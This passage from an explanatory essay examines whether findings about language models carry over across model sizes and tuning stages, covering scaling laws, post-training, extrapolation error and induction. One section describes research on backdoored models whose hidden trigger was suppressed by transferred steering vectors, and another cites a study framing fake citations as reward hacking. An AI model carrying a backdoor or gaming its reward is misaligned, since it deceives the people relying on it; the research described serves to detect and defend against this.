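# Whether a finding at one model size and tuning stage holds at others

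## Model size, tuning stage and the claims made about them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Developers usually release these models in families of different sizes that share most of their data and methods. Many sizes come in two versions, one trained only on raw text and one trained further for use as an assistant. Researchers who study how language models behave test some of these versions, but their conclusions can be broader than their tests. For example, a study of one assistant with 8 billion parameters may end with a claim about "language models", or a comparison of two versions at a single size with one about "instruction tuning". Whether such a generalization is sound depends on how behaviour changes with size and training, and on which combinations of the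 two anyone has measured.

### Parameters, compute and the logarithmic axis

A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a family of eight models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Larger open models exist. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) includes a ranking from June 2026 in which the largest model of known size has 1.6 trillion parameters.

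A model's parameters can be counted in more than one way. A mixture-of-experts model holds many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token, so it has a total size and a smaller active size. One such model, in the Gemma 4 family, has 26 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have 5 and 8 billion in total, of which the Gemma Team counts 2.3 and 4.5 billion as "effective". The mixture-of-experts model is the fourth smallest of the family's five models by total parameters, but the second smallest by active or effective parameters. A plot of some behaviour against size could therefore change shape depending only on which count is used.

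Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual approximation as C ≈ 6 × N × T, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. Model size and compute often rise together, though at different rates. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Google trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9-billion-parameter one on 8 trillion. By that approximation, the larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters but took 18 times as much compute to train. If the two models behave differently, the reason may be the extra parameters or the extra training text.

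Researchers usually plot size on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 billion is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion. Part of the reason is legibility. On an ordinary axis seven of the eight Qwen3 models would crowd into the first seventh of the plot. The other part is mathematical. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's performance to its size, data or compute, and the best-known ones are power laws. Zhao and colleagues reproduce one that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted in 2020, for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

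L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = 0.076 × (log N_c − log N), which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of size multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The logarithmic size axis also makes large gaps look small. The gap between 235 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters takes up about as much room as the gap between 0.6 billion and 4 billion.

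### From base model to assistant

A base model has had only the first stage of training, called pre-training. This stage uses trillions of tokens of text and raises the probability the model assigns to that text, calculated as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (the full objective is in Shi, 2025, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*). The resulting model continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common on the web (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers do not offer base models as assistants. Qwen describes one of its recent base models as meant for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction".

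Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training, and its usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects instructions with good responses and continues the next-token training on them. Unlike in pre-training, the text follows a fixed layout, the chat template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and the loss generally counts only the tokens of the response. For an instruction I and a response C₁, …, Cₙ, this loss is −Σ log P(Cⱼ | I, C₁, …, Cⱼ₋₁).

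Preference tuning uses comparisons of whole responses. People, or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Supervised tuning shows the model only responses to imitate, whereas preference tuning also uses responses to avoid. According to Lambert, preference tuning mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

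In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math or coding problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is the stage most associated with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. RLHF also uses reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from a model of human preferences rather than a check of correctness.

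Models with the same stage label can have had very different training. Lambert puts the supervised step at about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 assistant, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The order of stages also varies. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes two IBM Granite models that went through supervised tuning, then five rounds of reinforcement learning, then DPO, while *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The Qwen Team put synthetic instructions and question-answer text into Qwen3's pre-training data, so even a Qwen3 base model has already been trained on some of what supervised tuning would teach it.

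### Two meanings of "instruction tuning"

Zhao and colleagues, Lambert and Shi all define instruction tuning narrowly, as the supervised step alone. Developers also use the term for all of post-training. The Gemma 4 report has a section headed "Instruction Tuning" that covers everything between the base models and the released assistants, and it refers back to the previous generation's approach. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes that approach as distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one) and a phase of reinforcement learning. The "instruction-tuned" models of *Gemma 2* (2024) were produced by supervised tuning, RLHF and averaging the models from the different phases.

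The two meanings are easy to confuse. *A Dialectic Pipeline* lists all three of those operations for Gemma 2, but in a footnote it defines the instruction-tuned version it uses as the output of supervised tuning. A researcher who compares that model with its base version measures the joint effect of all three. Supervised tuning might account for all of the difference or none of it, and RLHF might have undone part of what supervised tuning did. Separating their effects requires the intermediate versions, which some developers now publish. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, accompanies a model whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from every training stage.

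### The grid of cells and the tuning effect

Family, size and tuning stage together pick out a cell, and one can lay out all the models a claim might concern as a grid of such cells. A base model and a tuned model of the same family and size form a matched pair. If Y is a score on some test and s is the size, the tuning effect is

D(s) = Y_tuned(s) − Y_base(s).

A positive D(s) means that tuning raised the score at size s. The subtraction isolates the effect of tuning only if the two models differ in nothing else. The tuned model's true parent may not be the base model with the most obvious name. For *Coopshift* (2026), a comparison of 21 checkpoints from seven lines of descent, the researchers had to choose between two untuned releases of InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters, the documented parent of the supervised version and another that had received additional pre-training. One base model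 can also have several tuned descendants. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents an eight-stage post-training of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, whose developer had already released its own tuned version, so D has two values at that size, each measuring the effect of a different tuning process.

Lambert explains that evaluators often score base models by the probability they give to the correct option, and tuned models by the answer they write out. If Y is scored differently for the base and tuned models in a pair, D mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the scoring method.

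Comparing D across sizes also requires the same tuning at each size. The Qwen Team took its flagship Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training but produced the smaller ones by distillation from larger models, so a difference in D between a small and a large Qwen3 model could come from the tuning method rather than size. The Tülu 3 models are better suited to this comparison. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses them at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with the same recipe and four checkpoints, from base to final release, at each size.

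### Four claims of rising strength

The grid below is invented. It shows the percentage of questions that models from two families answer correctly at five sizes, given in billions of parameters. "Final" means after the developer's whole pipeline, and a dash marks a cell that nobody has measured.

| Family and stage | 1B | 4B | 16B | 64B | 256B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base | 40 | 46 | – | 58 | – |
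| A, supervised | 41 | 48 | – | 62 | – |
| A, final | 42 | 50 | 58 | 66 | 74 |
| B, base | – | 44 | – | – | – |
| B, supervised | – | – | – | – | – |
| B, final | – | 47 | – | 61 | – |

The weakest claim, that the final 4B model of family A answers 50% of the questions correctly, covers only one model size and one tuning stage. Supporting it requires one measurement, with enough questions to make the percentage stable.

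A claim about tuning at one size needs a comparison of the same model before and after tuning. At 4B, family A's full tuning pipeline raises the score from 46 to 50, so D(4) = +4. Supervised tuning alone raises it by 2, so a paper that didn't specify which it meant by "the effect of instruction tuning" could correctly report either +4 or +2.

A trend is a claim about how a score, or a tuning effect, changes with size. Family A has complete base-to-final pairs at 1B, 4B and 64B, with effects of +2, +4 and +8. These fit the formula D(s) = 2 + 2 log₄ s exactly, so the effect grows by two points with every fourfold increase in size. Anyone who claims this trend is claiming that the effect grows with size, not only that it changes, and that the pattern holds throughout the range, including at sizes between the measured ones.

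"Instruction tuning makes language models more accurate" is a claim about all models. Nothing in the grid contradicts it, since family B's only complete pair also shows a gain (3 points). But only four of the ten possible base-to-final pairs are complete, and the claim also covers families outside the grid. One true exception would refute it. Because the sentence mentions no model size or family, a reader may take it to apply everywhere, even if the author meant it as shorthand for the result at 4B.

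### Endpoints, interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means estimating a value between measured sizes. Family A has base scores of 46 at 4B and 58 at 64B, but none at 16B. On a logarithmic axis, 16B is halfway between those sizes, so the estimated base score is 52. The final model scored 58 at 16B, which makes the estimated tuning effect +6. On an ordinary axis, 16B is only a fifth of the way from 4B to 64B, so the estimated base score drops to 48.4 and the effect rises to +9.6. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, though here the measured scores on both sides at least constrain it.

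The formula for family A gives a tuning effect of +10 at 256B. This is an extrapolation, meaning an estimate outside the measured range, and no pair was measured at a larger size to constrain it.

The endpoints of a claim are the smallest and largest model sizes to which its author means it to apply, and an endpoint is unmeasured if nobody tested a model there. The same data can therefore cover the endpoints of one claim and miss those of another. For example, the trend in family A's tuning effect has both endpoints measured if it is claimed for 1B to 64B. If the claim extends to 256B, its upper endpoint is unmeasured, because a tuning effect requires scores for both the base and final models, and only the final model has a score at that size. The missing base score doesn't affect the trend in the final models' own scores, which rise from 42 to 74 and are measured up to 256B.

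The measured cells are compatible with a missing 256B base score of 64, 74 or 78. If the score were 64, tuning would add 10 points, as the formula predicts. At 74 tuning would make no difference, and at 78 it would lower the score by 4 points, a kind of sign reversal that does occur in real families.

Corners of this sort are often empty. Users of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, have repeatedly asked for the base version of Qwen3-32B, which the Qwen Team tested and scored in the Qwen3 report. Even less is available for closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's interface. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* restricts its main tests to open models because closed ones offer no base version to compare with. The size of closed models is usually secret too. The top entry in the Gemma Team's ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, has no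 parameter count listed. An outsider can test such a model but can't compute its D(s) or tell what its s is.

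## What a result at one model size says about other sizes

Suppose a researcher tunes a model with 4 billion parameters and its score on some test goes up. If she then claims that the same tuning would help a 64-billion-parameter model, she is relying on more than her measurement. In full, her argument is:

1. The tuning raises the score at 4 billion parameters.
2. The larger model resembles the smaller one in everything the effect depends on.
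3. Between the two sizes, the effect meets no threshold that switches it on or off, no ceiling on the score, and no opposing mechanism strong enough to outweigh it.
4. Therefore the tuning also raises the score at 64 billion parameters.

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model, its training data or its prompt. The effect of any intervention at one model size will carry over to another if the two models are similar in everything the effect depends on. But researchers rarely know all of these factors, so they also have to assume that nothing unexpected happens between the two sizes.

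### Whether the effect is stable at the measured size

A result at one model size can depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT2-Small, a model with 125 million parameters, on two versions of a collection of web text called DCLM: the original and one with more of the repeated text removed. The original produced the better model at one learning rate, but the other version did at a slightly higher rate.

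Both rates were typical choices. A researcher who tried only one would have had a real measurement at 125 million parameters, but the effect might not have appeared again in a second training run at the same size, let alone at a larger size.

### The extrapolator's circle

The problem of induction, which David Hume described in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), applies to inferences from one model size to another but is too general to help with them. Anyone who reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Experience can't justify this assumption without circularity, because any argument from experience already relies on it. The problem counts just as much against expecting the 4-billion-parameter model to behave tomorrow as it did today.

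Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised a narrower difficulty in *Brute Science* (1996), a book about animal experiments. A drug test on rats is informative about people only if rats and people are alike in the causes that matter. To find out whether they are, researchers seem to need the experiments on people that the rat tests were meant to replace. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

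Steel replied that researchers can learn enough about the target without repeating the whole experiment on it. They work out the mechanism in an animal, then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. An early difference that matters should also affect later stages, so checking the later stages can be enough. One of his examples was aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. Researchers could compare how rat, mouse and human livers process the toxin and judge that rats were the better guide to humans, without giving the toxin to people.

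The reply works only where researchers know the mechanism, which they don't for most behaviours of language models. They can still compare observable behaviour, such as the mistakes models make. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to math questions from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label the type of mistake in each. The most common types kept roughly the same order and relative frequency in the 72-billion-parameter model. The same was true in the Llama family. The pooled mistakes of the three small Qwen models matched those of the large one better than any single small model's did.

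This is good evidence that models within a family fail in similar ways, but weaker evidence that they fail for the same reasons. Different mechanisms can produce the same type of mistake, and having one model label all the mistakes might make them look more alike than they are. The comparison also required answers from the large model, which usually doesn't exist yet when a developer uses small training runs to plan a large one.

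### Thresholds and opposing mechanisms

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) found a threshold that an experimenter could easily have missed. They studied whether a model can recognise that texts share the same underlying structure when they are presented differently, such as one fact stated in English and in Swahili. To create an extreme case, they copied the model's vocabulary several times, so that the same sentence could appear in up to eight versions with no tokens in common. Models trained on several versions learned more slowly than models trained on one and ended with a higher loss.

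Howe and Wingate then added "translation" examples, which show the same text in two versions side by side. In a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on eight versions, these examples made little difference while they were a quarter of the training data or less, and the loss stayed 0.35 to 0.44 above that of a model trained on a single version. The gap shrank to about 0.2 once they were half the data, so a researcher who had stopped at a quarter would have concluded that translation examples don't help. With only two versions, the same examples made the model slightly worse, and the gap grew from 0.15 to 0.24 as their share rose. These thresholds were in the share of translation examples and the number of versions, but similar ones could exist in model size.

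An effect can also change sign without any threshold. Suppose that a base model's score is 30 + 10 log₁₀ s, where s is its size in billions of parameters, and that the tuned model's score is 36 + 7 log₁₀ s. Both scores rise smoothly with size. The tuning effect is

D(s) = 6 − 3 log₁₀ s,

which is +6 points at 1 billion parameters, +3 at 10 billion, zero at 100 billion and −3 at a trillion. These numbers are invented, but the pattern could have an ordinary cause. Tuning might teach a skill that small models lack and larger ones acquire in pre-training, while doing some damage that doesn't shrink with size. Researchers who measured only the 1-billion-parameter pair would see the benefit outweigh the damage and have no sign that the balance was changing.

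### Same sign, same ranking, same magnitude

A claim that a result "carries over" to larger models can mean that the effect has the same sign, that competing methods keep the same ranking, or that the effect has the same magnitude. If every method's effect keeps its magnitude, the signs and the ranking are preserved too, but the same signs and ranking don't guarantee the same magnitudes. The signs can also stay the same while the ranking changes. For example, two methods that add 4 and 2 points to a small model might add 1 and 3 points to a large one, so both still help but the second is now better.

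Wu and colleagues give examples of all three. Their method puts critiques of small models' mistakes into a larger model's prompt. They tested it with two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Model size | No examples in prompt | With critiques | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32B | 82.4 | 93.6 | 11.2 |
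| GSM8K | 72B | 88.5 | 95.4 | 6.9 |
| MATH | 32B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 17.1 |
| MATH | 72B | 63.2 | 84.0 | 20.8 |

The effect has the same sign everywhere, though most of the gain also appeared when the prompt held five ordinary worked examples instead. The gain shrank with model size on GSM8K and grew on MATH. Part of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, because the 72-billion-parameter model had only 11.5 points left to gain on GSM8K. As a share of the remaining errors, the improvement was nearly constant, at 64% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger. Whether the magnitude carried over therefore depends on whether one measures it in points or as a share of remaining errors.

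The ranking of alternatives was less stable across model sizes. Wu and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer counts. On MATH, seven votes scored higher than three at 32 billion parameters (58.6% against 56.9%) but lower at 72 billion (81.0% against 81.6%). The second gap is small enough to be chance, even on 5,000 questions. Still, when several alternatives score close together, the best one at one size may not be the best at another.

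### The case for small "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make an unusually confident case for transfer between model sizes. They want governments to require any laboratory that releases a frontier AI model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters and the same training data and objectives, and it would be post-trained by distillation from the large model. Outside researchers would develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory would apply them to the original. An analog with 8 billion parameters is estimated to cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget.

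Their main experimental evidence concerns steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that shift its behaviour in a particular way when added while the model runs. In one experiment they describe, Oozeer (one of the proposal's authors) and colleagues found a steering vector in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a back door, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. Once translated by a small trained network, the vector also worked in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

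In these tests the effects kept their sign and most of their magnitude. However, the models differed in size by at most eight times, while the proposed limits on analogs imply gaps of 20 to 200 times. The researchers also needed the internals of both models to fit the translation step, so someone who had only the analog could not have fitted it.

Upadhyay and colleagues give two reasons to expect transfer over wider gaps. The first is that models' internal representations become more alike as models grow, perhaps because they all learn the same regularities in the world. If this is right, two very large models should resemble each other closely, but a small model may not resemble a large one, because small models have converged least. The second is that small networks store several features along the same direction, while larger ones gradually give each feature its own. They take the features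 themselves to be stable across sizes. But if features share a direction in the small model, a steering vector could have side effects in one model that it wouldn't have in the other.

The second reason is that capabilities improve smoothly and predictably with size. Even where they do, the effect of an intervention is a difference between two scores, and that difference can change sign while both scores rise smoothly, as in the invented example above.

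Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only in frontier-scale models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Their proposal is stronger as a way to find methods worth trying than as a substitute for testing the large model. A laboratory that tests each method on its own model before relying on it can tolerate some methods failing to transfer.

### Choosing training data with small models

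Developers rely on results from small models when they choose training data for large ones. Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train a small "proxy" model on each and pick the dataset that produces the best one. This requires only that the datasets rank the same way at both sizes.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often the training dataset that gives the better small model also gives the better large one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds, and compared all 300 pairs of datasets by the models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The dataset that gave the better 150-million-parameter model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model for about 80% of the pairs; guessing would be right for 50%. Because they scaled the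 amount of training text with model size, each 150-million-parameter run took only about 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter run.

An 80% success rate is useful for screening, but it means that about 60 of the 300 comparisons were wrong. Some of these may be crossovers, where one dataset is worse for small models and better for large ones, which a ranking made at a single size can't reveal. Magnusson and colleagues saw frequent crossovers in their data but found it hard to tell real ones from noise, because scores at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between random seeds. The success rate also varied between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, very small models already predicted the ranking well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted it better than chance were partly trained versions of the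 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

Wang and colleagues object that DataDecide used the same training settings for every dataset. A developer would tune the settings to the chosen dataset before the full run, and the dataset that is best under fixed settings may not be best after tuning. They therefore tuned the settings of their large models separately for each of 23 datasets. The rank correlation between the small and large models' dataset rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used learning rates below 0.0001.

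Their explanation starts from a single training step. The resulting change in loss on held-out text is approximately

Δ ≈ −ηa + (η²/2)b,

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step's direction matches the direction that would reduce this loss, and b measures the curvature of the loss along the step. A negative Δ is an improvement. Suppose one dataset has a = 5 and b = 80, and another has a = 4 and b = 20. The first is better when η is below 1/30, and the second is better above that. At a very low learning rate, a decides the ranking almost alone. It mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the held-out text, and that ordering of datasets tends to stay the same in models of different sizes.

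This resembles Steel's answer to the extrapolator's circle. Wang and colleagues found a way in which small and large models are alike, then changed the small experiment so that its result depended mainly on that similarity. They also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, a much simpler kind of network, but the proof doesn't cover language models. Both studies tested models only up to 1 billion parameters, and the largest open models are more than a thousand times that size.

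### Inferring upward and downward

A null result in a small model is weak evidence about larger ones. If the model gets almost every question wrong, its score will stay near zero even with an intervention that would help a more capable model. On two coding tests, Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' accuracy was so low that it was little better than chance at predicting which dataset was better. When they instead used the probability the small models assigned to correct answers, about 80% of the predictions were right. The choice of dataset had affected the small models too, but accuracy was too coarse a measure to show it. Switching to probability did not help with two math tests.

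An effect found in a small model can also fail to appear in larger ones if it results from the small model's limited capacity. Howe and Wingate trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. Models that saw the facts only as biographies recalled 83.8% of them in that format. When the training data also included the same facts as questions and answers, recall in the biography format fell to 18.8%. Howe and Wingate attribute the drop to the two formats competing for limited capacity, and they had chosen the number of people to make memorisation difficult at this size. A much larger model would probably have room for both formats. Producing a similar effect in it would presumably require more people as well, because the effect depends on the number of facts per parameter.

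An intervention that helps a large model may not help a small one, because the small model may lack an ability that the intervention uses. One version of the method in CritICL asks the model to predict what kinds of mistake it is likely to make on a question, then shows it critiques of similar mistakes. This helped models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but a model with 1.5 billion might predict its mistakes badly and gain nothing. A null result in a large model can also mislead, since the model may gain nothing because it already has the skill being taught, which a smaller model could still learn.

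### How researchers word their limits

Howe and Wingate's title refers to language models in general, but in the text they limit their claims by model size. Their main experiments use models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, and they write that the problem may disappear in larger models. They also trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese text. The larger of these had too little training for their size, so Howe and Wingate say they make no claim about how larger models handle several languages. They cite studies that found similar failures in models with 7 billion parameters or more, but say these studies are too limited to settle the question.

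Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, describe the limits of their findings more hopefully. They compared base models with the developers' instruction-tuned versions, which had been through the whole tuning pipeline, on tasks such as predicting a particular person's opinions from a few examples. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. All the models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters. They say they have "no reason to believe that our findings will not scale", but add that this still needs testing.

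That sentence means only that there is no known reason to doubt that the findings will hold in larger models, though it is easy to read as a prediction that they will. There may also be few reasons to be confident, and the range of sizes is too narrow to provide many, since the largest model has less than twice the parameters of the smallest.

Sorensen and colleagues' results do contain a hint that the effect varies between models. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured how much probability the models gave to the right answers. Tuning made this worse in all 50 comparisons for Gemma (12 billion parameters) and Qwen (14 billion), but in only 11 of 25 for Llama (8 billion). They also tested how closely models could match a target distribution of answers. They report that tuning did harm on every task, but in their table the tuned Llama model came closer to the target than its base version on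 a task about random draws from an urn.

The harm might be milder in smaller models or in the Llama family. With only one size tested per family, we can't tell which explanation is right. Running the same tests on the base and tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would show whether the harm grows with size within that family.

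## Why an unmeasured endpoint weakens a trend

Testing several model sizes, rather than one, lets a researcher see which way an effect is moving. Suppose she has matched pairs at 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters and finds tuning effects of +1, +3 and +5 points. She concludes that tuning helps more as models grow, and that it will help even more at 100 billion parameters. But she has not measured the effect at that size, and her prediction could be wrong because extrapolation magnifies the noise in her measurements, or because the true trend does not have the shape she assumed.

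### Two forecasts for 100 billion parameters

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of model size in billions of parameters. The measured sizes are at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the target is at x = 2. Suppose the measured effects have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of an estimate.

The straight line that best fits the three points has an intercept of 3, the average effect, because the x values average zero. Its slope is

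(−1 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 5) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 2,

or two points for every tenfold increase in size. At x = 2 the line reaches 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. The same forecast is a weighted sum of the three measurements:

−(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 3 + (4/3) × 5 = 7.

The variance of a weighted sum of independent measurements is the sum of each measurement's variance times its squared weight. Here that is 4/9 + 1/9 + 16/9 = 7/3, which gives a standard error of 1.53 and an interval of about ±3.0. If the trend is a straight line, the effect at 100 billion parameters probably lies between +4 and +10.

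Now let the trend bend. The simplest curve that can do so is a parabola, and for any parabola D(2) − 3D(1) + 3D(0) − D(−1) = 0. Rearranging gives

D(2) = D(−1) − 3D(0) + 3D(1) = 1 − 9 + 15 = 7.

The forecast is the same, but the weights are now 1, −3 and 3. The variance is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, so the standard error is 4.36 and the interval is about ±8.5. The effect could be anywhere from −1.5 to +15.5, so the researcher can't tell whether tuning helps or harms.

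The extra uncertainty comes from the bend, D(−1) − 2D(0) + D(1). The parabola's forecast equals the line's forecast plus 5/3 of the bend. The researcher measured the bend as zero, but with a standard error of √6, or about 2.4, so her data are compatible with any value between −4.8 and +4.8, including −4.2, which would bring the forecast down to zero. The line gives a narrower interval only because fitting a line assumes the bend is exactly zero.

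Her three points lie exactly on the line, which is partly luck with errors this large. If she had estimated the noise from their scatter around the line, as regression software usually does, she would have found none and reported an interval of zero width.

### Prediction error away from the data

The same reasoning works for any forecast that is a weighted sum of measurements. Call the forecast P, the weights wᵢ and the measurement errors eᵢ. At a target x*, the forecast misses the true effect by

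P(x*) − D(x*) = Σ wᵢeᵢ + [Σ wᵢD(xᵢ) − D(x*)].

The first term is noise. If every measurement has standard error σ, this term has standard error σ√(Σwᵢ²). For a straight line fitted to n sizes, that becomes

σ √( 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ),

where x̄ is the average of the measured x values. The error is smallest in the middle of the data and grows with distance from it, more slowly if the measured sizes are widely spread. In the example the line's interval is ±1.1 at 1 billion parameters, ±1.8 at 10 billion, ±3.0 at 100 billion and ±4.3 at a trillion. The parabola's interval at a trillion is ±20.5. To forecast what a new measurement would show, and not just the true effect, one adds 1 under the square root to allow for the new measurement's own noise.

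The bracket in the first formula is the error due to shape. It does not depend on σ, so it would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Testing each model on four times as many questions halves the noise that comes from the choice of questions but does not change the bracket. With a standard error of 0.8 instead of 1, the parabola's interval in the example would just exclude zero. The researcher would then know the sign of the effect if the trend is a parabola, but she cannot check that with three sizes.

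A family of curves makes the size of the problem plain:

D(x) = 3 + 2x − k(x³ − x).

Since x³ − x is zero at −1, 0 and 1, these curves pass through all three measurements for any value of k. At 100 billion parameters, the curve reaches 7 − 6k, which is +7 for k = 0 (the straight line), +1 for k = 1 and −5 for k = 2.

### Where to put a fourth measurement

The researcher can add only one more matched pair and has to choose its size. The table shows the interval for the effect at 100 billion parameters after each choice, assuming the new measurement has a standard error of 1 in every case.

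| Fourth measurement | Assuming a line | Assuming a parabola |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±3.0 | ±8.5 |
| At 3B | ±2.7 | ±8.3 |
| At 100B | ±1.6 | ±1.9 |

A pair at 3 billion parameters barely helps, because that size lies between sizes she has already measured. Even a perfect measurement there would leave the parabola's interval at ±7.9. The pair wouldn't separate the rival curves either, because those with k = 0 and k = 2 differ by only 0.7 points at 3 billion parameters, which is less than one standard error, compared with 12 points at 100 billion.

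Measuring a pair at 100 billion parameters gives an interval of ±2.0 without assuming any shape for the trend. It also tests the straight line. If the measured effect there were −1, the line's forecast of +7 would be off by 8 points, or 4.4 standard errors after counting the noise in both numbers, and the researcher would have to reject the line. The result would not rule out the parabola, because its forecast was so uncertain that a miss of 8 points is only 1.8 standard errors.

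### Rival curves and the case for simplicity

Most people would still bet on the straight line over the curve with k = 2. Both fit the data perfectly, so the fit can't be the reason. In *When a good fit can be bad*, an article on computational models of cognition, Pitt and Myung warn that a close fit can come from features of a model unrelated to the process behind the data.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this difficulty its best-known form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) calls the "grue-paradox". For some chosen future date, an object is "grue" if it is green and examined before that date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. The usual rule of induction, which is to expect the rest to be like the ones observed, therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue"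 equally, though the second implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism compares Goodman's example to the ordinary case of fitting a curve to points, where many curves pass through all the points, however many there are.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in successful predictions far more often than "grue". By that standard, a straight line on logarithmic axes is well entrenched for the loss of base models, where power laws have a long record, but it has no comparable record for tuning effects measured in percentage points. A bend in the trend for these effects is also far less contrived than "grue", since two ordinary mechanisms that grow at different rates can produce one.

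Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simplicity has a statistical justification. They relied on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. He estimated how well a family of curves will predict new data by taking the log-likelihood of its best-fitting member and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. In the example, the line and the parabola fit equally well, but the line has two adjustable parameters and the parabola has three, so the line scores one unit higher.

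This is a good reason to prefer the line for predicting new measurements at 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters. It is a much weaker reason at 100 billion, because Akaike's estimate assumes that the new data come from the same model sizes as the old. An extra parameter in the fitted curve can add little error inside the measured range but a lot outside it, and so can leaving out a real bend.

Forster and Sober also noticed a problem with counting parameters. A "family" whose only member is the curve with k = 1 has no adjustable parameters and fits perfectly, so Akaike's formula ranks it above the family of all straight lines, even though nobody would have thought of it before seeing the data. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* answers that trading fit against simplicity works only among families one has some reason to consider independently of the current data.

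A reason to prefer one curve over another has to come from knowledge of the subject. A researcher may reasonably prefer a curve for a new model family if the same kind of curve has predicted the same kind of score at held-out sizes in several other families, or if she understands the mechanism and knows that it produces that shape. Her knowledge can also count against the simple curve. For example, accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a tuning effect can't keep rising by two points with every tenfold increase in size forever.

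### Structural breaks

A parabola bends steadily, but a trend can also follow one course up to some size and a different one after it. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a formula for such trends, which joins several power laws end to end. With a single break it is

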